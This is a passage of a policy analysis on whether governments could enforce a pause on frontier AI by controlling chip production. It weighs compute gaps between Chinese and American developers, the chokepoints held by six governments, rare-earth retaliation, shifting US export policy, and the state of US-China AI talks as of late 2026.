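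They did this with far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and o1 took perhaps 4 × 10^25, though that estimate is speculative.

A lag of seven months with a tenth of the compute also gives a rough estimate of g. The compute behind the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is 2.6-fold in seven months. If Chinese compute grows equally fast, a Chinese developer seven months behind has about a quarter of what the American leader used, and better methods have to make up a factor of about four:

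4^(12/7) ≈ 11

This is close to Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year. The calculation is crude, because the tenfold gap compares company budgets, not single training runs. But it suggests that followers gain on the leaders much faster than threefold a year.

The gap between Chinese and American models may be wider than test scores imply. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key tests but was well behind at offensive cyber tasks in government tests.

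The gap also widens and narrows over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. A single measurement can therefore make followers look nearly level or far behind, depending on when it is taken.

### Does the frontier still depend on compute?

Defenders of compute controls reply that followers do not advance the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute behind them. On this view, better methods mainly let developers match what the leaders had some months earlier with less compute, while new abilities still come from using more of it.

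That share is probably too high. It rests partly on GPT-4.5 having used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best model in the first part of the data, a mid-sized Llama from Meta. OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023, so the starting point was well below the real frontier. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased only about 14-fold between the two periods. GPT-5 is also evidence against such a high share, because it was better than GPT-4.5 with less training.

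A broader version of the reply survives these objections. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, not on final training runs. Developers with little compute can invent new methods, copy published ones or distill stronger models, but they could overtake the leaders only with new methods, which take many experiments to find. Most of the major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute by several times without eliminating it.

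If total compute matters this much, an agreement that caps only the largest training runs leaves part of what drives frontier progress unrestricted. Companies could still run thousands of permitted experiments and use the results to train better models under the cap. Limiting research compute too would slow the improvement in methods, so the cap would weaken more slowly.

A pause would also give followers time to catch up. With the leading models frozen, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match them in about a year at g = 10, or two years at g = 3. To surpass them, it would have to run large experiments of its own and keep the chips hidden the whole time.

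## Which governments hold these levers, and would they use them together?

Six governments have some control over AI chip production: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Most of them would have to act at the same time to halt production, and each would lose money or security by doing so.

### Whose consent would stop production?

Taiwan could stop most AI chip production alone, because TSMC dominates both fabrication and packaging. But Taiwan has no power over Huawei, which makes enough chips to exceed even the loosest proposed cap. So the smallest group of governments that could, in principle, enforce a pause is Taiwan and China.

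In practice, a halt by only two governments would leave large gaps. Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, TSMC has a factory in Arizona, and buyers would pay a great deal to expand production at all three. Memory has the same problem. If South Korea halted production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but the American firm Micron continued, Micron's 18% share would be enough for roughly 4 million H100-equivalents a year, judging by Nvidia's output in 2026. A halt that other firms couldn't quickly undo would therefore need China, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to take part.

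The Netherlands and Japan couldn't stop chip production at once, because the machines their companies have already sold would keep running until they needed parts or repairs. These two governments matter more for preventing anyone from building new factories later.

| Government | What it could stop | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | chip design, Micron's memory, foreign factories that use American tools | its lead over China, and much of Nvidia's business |
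| China | production by Huawei, SMIC and CXMT | the only AI chips that Washington can't cut off |
| Taiwan | about 90% of advanced wafers and nearly all CoWoS | AI chip revenue, and some of its importance to its defenders |
| South Korea | 83% of HBM | its memory makers' most sought-after product |
| Netherlands | ASML's machines and their servicing | part of ASML's sales |
| Japan | equipment from Nikon and Tokyo Electron | part of those firms' sales |

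American export law also covers foreign chips made with American tools or software, so the United States and China could try to force a halt even if the other four governments objected. Inspectors would still need permission to enter factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

Taiwan would lose less from a pause than one might expect, because other countries would still depend on it for phone and computer chips, which use most of its advanced wafers. Its legal status is a bigger obstacle to joining an agreement, because China claims the island and opposes its joining treaties as a state. Taiwan has got around this before, by joining the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

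The smaller governments also risk retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of simple chips within weeks. In November the Dutch suspended the order that had given them control. A government facing that risk would probably want promises from both the US and China before it stopped selling anything.

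### Hubs, and how others build around them

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why a few governments have so much of this power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to whatever is already well connected. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

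Farrell and Newman also expected targeted states to react. A state that has been cut off, or fears it will be, may leave the network, build a way around the hub, or retaliate with a hub it controls. A state that is only monitored has less reason to leave, since it still gets the goods. Where either approach would enforce a pause, this favours inspecting chips over withholding them.

China's turn to domestic chips fits the theory fairly well, although American controls did not start it. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the main controls. But the controls did change the market. Huawei became SMIC's most important customer only after it lost access to TSMC. Beijing has since also pushed companies toward domestic chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia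 chip designed for the Chinese market.

Building around the hub has been slow, though. Six years later, Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, among other things. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

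China and the United States have repeatedly responded to each other's export controls with their own. China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 30 September 2025 the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Nine days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet. It claimed control over foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, including those used to make AI chips in other countries. Exporters would have needed case-by-case approval for uses that included making advanced processors and memory.

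In November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, both governments suspended these measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension by two months on 9 November 2026. Washington did the same that day in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of export controls on strategic metals, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

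| Measure | Government | Introduced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China | December 2024 | suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | in force |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | September 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods | China | October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

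The suspension never covered the licences from April 2025, which still limit supply. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said it was working with China so that shipments "return to appropriate levels", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Other countries are also reducing their dependence on China for rare earths, but this can take years. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and took roughly a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

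The exchange also weakened American chip controls. The Affiliates Rule would have made it harder for blacklisted Chinese companies to buy through subsidiaries, which are similar to the shell companies behind some of the worst leaks. Washington gave up the rule to maintain its supply of rare earths. As long as the two countries use their hubs against each other, each can bargain away part of the other's control. If both joined an agreement, they would use the same hubs together against any state that stayed out, and that state would have trouble getting either chips or magnets.

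### How steady is American policy?

The United States has the most legal power over chips, so other governments need to know whether it will keep to a policy, and its record of doing so since January 2025 is poor.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it took effect. It also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then allowed them again in July. The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks. Each of these policies lasted less than five months, while Scher and colleagues want a pause to last for decades.

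In January 2026 the administration began allowing case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and put a 25% tariff on the chip. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Policy tightened again with the November 2026 rule on renting chips, which also restored Biden-era restrictions meant to keep Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Washington had not been fully enforcing those restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China. In its press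 release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say that others wrote its rule. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also negotiates with China on trade and AI, so the same official is now involved in both chip controls and trade concessions.

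Congress is trying to make the controls harder to reverse. Its leaders plan to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

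- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including all of ASML's immersion lithography machines, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line. Negotiators softened one part, so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.
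- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The bills could still fail. Congress dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The 150 days look optimistic. After the American controls of October 2022, Japan took about nine months to bring matching equipment rules into force, and the Netherlands took about eleven. Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The MATCH Act would probably set off another rush. It would also give Chinese lithography companies the customers they have lacked, as Farrell and Newman's theory would predict.

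American policy has been steadier on the best AI chips, which Washington has kept off the legal market in China since October 2022, through two administrations. Most of the reversals concerned weaker chips or related rules. This record is good evidence that the United States will keep withholding its best chips from a rival, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to supply them or to stop making them.

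### Would withholding chips persuade China to sign?

Some people see denying China chips as a way to bring it into an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should block or delay their rivals' access to chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that join them. In his view, countries that held out would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI and wasn't proposing a pause, but Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies much the same idea to a treaty.

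*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues by contrast that the controls are weak, because smugglers get around them, developers such as DeepSeek make up for missing hardware with better methods, and countries increasingly compete on how widely they use AI, which doesn't always require the best chips. It also says that Washington's policy changes have left suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

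The Chatham House article is about slowing China down and doesn't discuss a treaty, but its argument also applies to one, because a threat to withhold something is only as strong as the loss it would cause. The article goes too far in treating chips as a constraint that is becoming less important. Companies with plenty of compute still produce most of the major advances, and two of the three controls the article would add, compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers, depend on knowing who has chips.

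A simple inequality shows where the two sides differ. China gains by signing if:

S + qA > F

S is the security China gets from knowing that its rivals have stopped too. A is the value of the chips and other benefits that members receive, and q is the chance that China gets them. F is what China could gain by staying out and continuing its own AI development.

Denying China chips makes access to them worth more and reduces what China can do alone, which is the case for using chips as leverage. Chatham House's evidence suggests that denial limits China less than its advocates hope. As Chinese chip production grows, China can do more alone and has less to gain from access. American unreliability also makes China less confident that signing a pause agreement would end the embargo, and a government that expects the embargo to continue whatever it does has little reason to sign.

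The history of nuclear export controls gives some support to both sides. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries restricted nuclear exports to it for more than three decades. The restrictions alone did not work, since India built its own industry and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But when the United States offered to reopen trade in the 2000s, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection.

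China has accepted a bargain of this kind before. In June 1991 the United States stopped licensing sales of fast computers and satellites to China because of China's missile exports. China promised in early 1992 to follow international guidelines on missile sales, and the United States lifted the sanctions that March. But in 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan, and it imposed new sanctions.

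The AI Overwatch Act would strengthen the threat but weaken the offer, because a president could no longer promise Blackwell chips in exchange for China's signature during the 18 months, and Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. These hurdles would delay any concession, but they might eventually raise q, because the next president would find it harder to withdraw a concession that Congress had approved.

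### What Beijing has said

China's official statements suggest that it would accept some kinds of control much more readily than others. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that AI should always remain under human control, and it supports risk-based testing and discussion of a new international body under the United Nations. It also says that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies or unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains.

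The Chinese embassy in Washington took the second position when the three bills advanced in July 2026. Its spokesperson said in a statement that the United States should "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

These are public positions, and China's own rare-earth licences also disrupt supply chains, but the positions suggest how Beijing would read a draft treaty. If the treaty mainly kept chips from countries that Washington distrusted, Chinese officials would probably see it as the embargo under another name. A treaty that counted and capped compute in both the United States and China would be closer to what Chinese officials have endorsed, although the 2023 document does not say whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

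Chip controls may have made cooperation harder, because a government that has spent four years under them has reason to suspect that a pause is meant to lock in the American lead. But a country that is behind gains more than the leader does when everyone stops, and that gain doesn't depend on American promises about chips.

### What the current talks control

The two governments have at least begun to talk about AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, but says analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue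 and incident channel* (2026), the White House has not said what would count as an incident.

Two months later in Shenzhen, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they still disagreed about chip controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce on rare earths expires.

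American officials have also limited how far the talks can go. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States, which has the most power over chips, rejects any global institution that might direct its use of that power. China supports a UN body but controls few of the world's best chips.

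Three wider initiatives go no further towards joint control:

- Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.
- On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported.
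- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

None of these, as described so far, would cap training, count chips or restrict chip sales. The Accord may be the most useful to a later agreement, because American auditors would gain practice inside the companies that a pause would have to monitor, including the largest chip designer. But it doesn't bind foreign companies or require the auditors to share their findings with China.

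The forums are also poorly suited to controlling chips because none includes both Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan does not belong to the United Nations or the G20. APEC, the Asia-Pacific group that met in Shenzhen, includes Taiwan, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands. An agreement to halt chip production would need a separate forum.
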